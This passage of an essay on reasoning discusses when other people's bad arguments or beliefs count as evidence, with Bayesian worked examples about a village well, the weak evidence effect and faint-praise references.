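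He also finds an unstated reason for doubt in some of Levy's cases. If Jo knows that most people who oppose lockdowns are Trump supporters, she presumably also knows that many other people support lockdowns, including some whose judgment she respects. Their disagreement with her would be a reason to reconsider even if she had never heard of the Trump supporters.

This is all true of people who already judge their own faults well. But most people rate themselves as less biased than others, so a reminder may be useful more often than Piovarchy suggests. The residents grew up with the same stories as the villagers, and they can easily check whether the stories affected their reading of the stain. They could repeat the test and ask someone from another district to read the stain without telling that person which well the water came from. If that person also sees arsenic, the residents can stop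 worrying about the stories.

### Reversed stupidity

Piovarchy recommends Yudkowsky's principle that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". There are so many ways to be wrong that you can rarely reach the truth by believing the opposite of what a foolish person believes. *Seq Rerun Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's original essay, gives the example of bloggers who take idiotic comments from their enemies as a sign that they must be doing something right, even though everyone on the internet gets such comments.

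Yudkowsky applies the principle to flying saucers, which many embarrassing people believe in. Their belief is evidence against aliens only if such believers would be less common in a world with aliens, perhaps because the aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. Otherwise, he says, it is not evidence.

The forum essay *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* argues that this is slightly too strong. In its example, one Mormon archaeologist claims to have discovered that Native Americans are descended from ancient Israelites, and another that Zulus are descended from Australian Aboriginal people. Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first claim, so the archaeologist might have made it without good evidence. Nobody seems to have a motive for believing the second, so it deserves more attention. If you then learned that many Mormons read their scripture as saying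 that Zulus came from Australia, you would have reason to lose interest in that claim too.

Suppose the claim about the Zulus has a 1% chance of being true before anyone makes it. If an archaeologist is twenty times as likely to announce it when it is true as when it is false, her announcement raises the probability to about 17%. If we then learn that her religion makes her almost as likely to announce it when it is false, the probability returns to about 1%. Learning that people believe something for bad reasons can therefore make it much less likely, but only by removing the support their testimony seemed to provide, so it can't lower the probability below the original 1%.

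The residents may have to make the same correction. If they raised their confidence from 90% to 96% because the village agreed with them, and then learn that the fear began with a drowning, they should go back to 90%, but they have no reason to go lower.

One reader of the essay described an exception. If many people badly want to find evidence for a claim and have found very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist. Suppose twenty people search separately, and each would have a 10% chance of finding good evidence if the claim were true. All twenty would then fail about 12% of the time. If they would certainly fail when the claim is false, their failure has a likelihood ratio of about 0.12, which can make the claim less likely. The failed search is the evidence against the claim, and it would count just as much if the searchers were brilliant.

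Piovarchy also gives practical reasons for ignoring bad company. People are often mistaken about what their opponents believe, partly because the news shows them the most extreme examples. A person who thinks nearly everyone is immoral could start to suspect every common belief, and would then treat widespread disagreement as confirmation. He adds that sharing beliefs with people you dislike is some evidence that you aren't just repeating what your own side says. This may reassure the residents a little if they have worried that they reject whatever the village believes.

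But ignoring such people can also waste evidence. Most of Piovarchy's arguments show that bad reasoners seldom provide evidence *against* what they believe. Those arguments don't rule out evidence in favour, such as the agreement that raised the residents from 90% to 96%.

### Weak arguments for your own side

Suppose a villager supports the residents at a meeting by saying that a dog once refused to drink from the well. This is a poor argument, but dogs may refuse bad water slightly more often than good water, so it seems the audience should be at least as worried as before. In practice, the argument may make them less worried.

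In 2011 the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman published experiments in which weak evidence for a prediction made people think the prediction less likely. They named this the weak evidence effect (Brown University, 2011). In one example, they asked how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025 (quoted in the forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*). Some participants first read that a bill passed by the Senate would give buyers of such cars a $250 tax credit. They gave lower answers than those who did not read about the bill. Yet other people who saw only the sentence about the tax credit rated it as evidence *for* more hybrid and electric cars.

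Another question, described by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), was how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives in 2010. The weak evidence was that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado.

Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that people concentrate too much on the weak evidence and so fail to consider other facts. Someone who would otherwise have thought about petrol prices and better batteries thinks about $250 instead. In all five experiments, participants had to decide quickly, so the results don't show how people would respond if they had time to think.

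The effect looks irrational, but a similar response to recommendations can be sensible. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) studies faint praise. If a reference for an academic job says only that James is polite and punctual, the reader will probably think less of him. These are good qualities, but the writer would surely have mentioned his research if it were any good.

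This is an argument from ignorance, which draws a conclusion from the absence of evidence. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) note in *How convinced should we be by negative evidence?* that people have regarded such arguments as fallacies since John Locke, although scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results. The inference is reasonable when the evidence would probably have appeared if it existed.

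Suppose half of all applicants are excellent. Suppose also that 90% of the excellent applicants are punctual, as are 75% of the others. If you happened to see James, an applicant, arrive on time, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, and the chance that he is excellent would rise from 50% to about 55%.

Now suppose you learn of James's punctuality in a letter from his supervisor that mentions nothing else of importance. The supervisor praises the work of 80% of excellent applicants and none of the others, so an excellent applicant has a 20% chance of getting a letter without such praise. Multiplying the ratio of 1.2 for punctuality by 0.2 gives 0.24, and the chance that James is excellent falls to about 19%. If the letter came from a neighbour who would have known about excellent work only 10% of the time, the combined ratio would be 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, and the chance would rise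 slightly, to 52%.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, apply this reasoning to persuasion in general. They predict that weak evidence will backfire only when listeners think the speaker wants to persuade them and would choose the strongest evidence available. Their experiment, the Stick Contest, tested how far the effect depends on these expectations. They report that a model of listeners who reason this way fitted the results better than the alternatives did.

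This explains the original experiments less clearly. A reader of *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* argued that people should consider why someone chose to tell them a particular fact, and participants may have assumed that the researchers picked the tax credit because it was the best news about hybrid cars. But nobody in those experiments was openly trying to persuade them. Fernbach's explanation could be right about the questionnaire even if readers of references are reasonable.

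A weak argument at the village meeting is evidence against the speaker's conclusion only if the speaker would probably have found and used a better one if it existed. Suppose a company that sells bottled water wants the village to close the well and has paid a chemist to analyse the water for a month. If the well contained arsenic, there would be a 95% chance that the chemist would find it and report it at the meeting, but she says only that the water has a slight smell. Her failure to report arsenic is 0.05 times as likely if the well contains it as if it doesn't, so the residents' confidence that it does should fall from 90% to about 31%, and they should test the water again.

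The villager with the story about the dog has no laboratory, so even if the well were full of arsenic, he might have only a 2% chance of having a better argument. His failure to give one has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which leaves the residents about 90% confident. The same is true of villagers who talk about the spirit, since they would talk about it whatever was in the water.

It also matters who chose the argument that readers hear. A newspaper that wants to mock the village may interview the man who has seen the spirit and leave out the nurse who kept a list of everyone who fell ill. Its readers will hear a bad argument for closing the well, even if the nurse had good ones.
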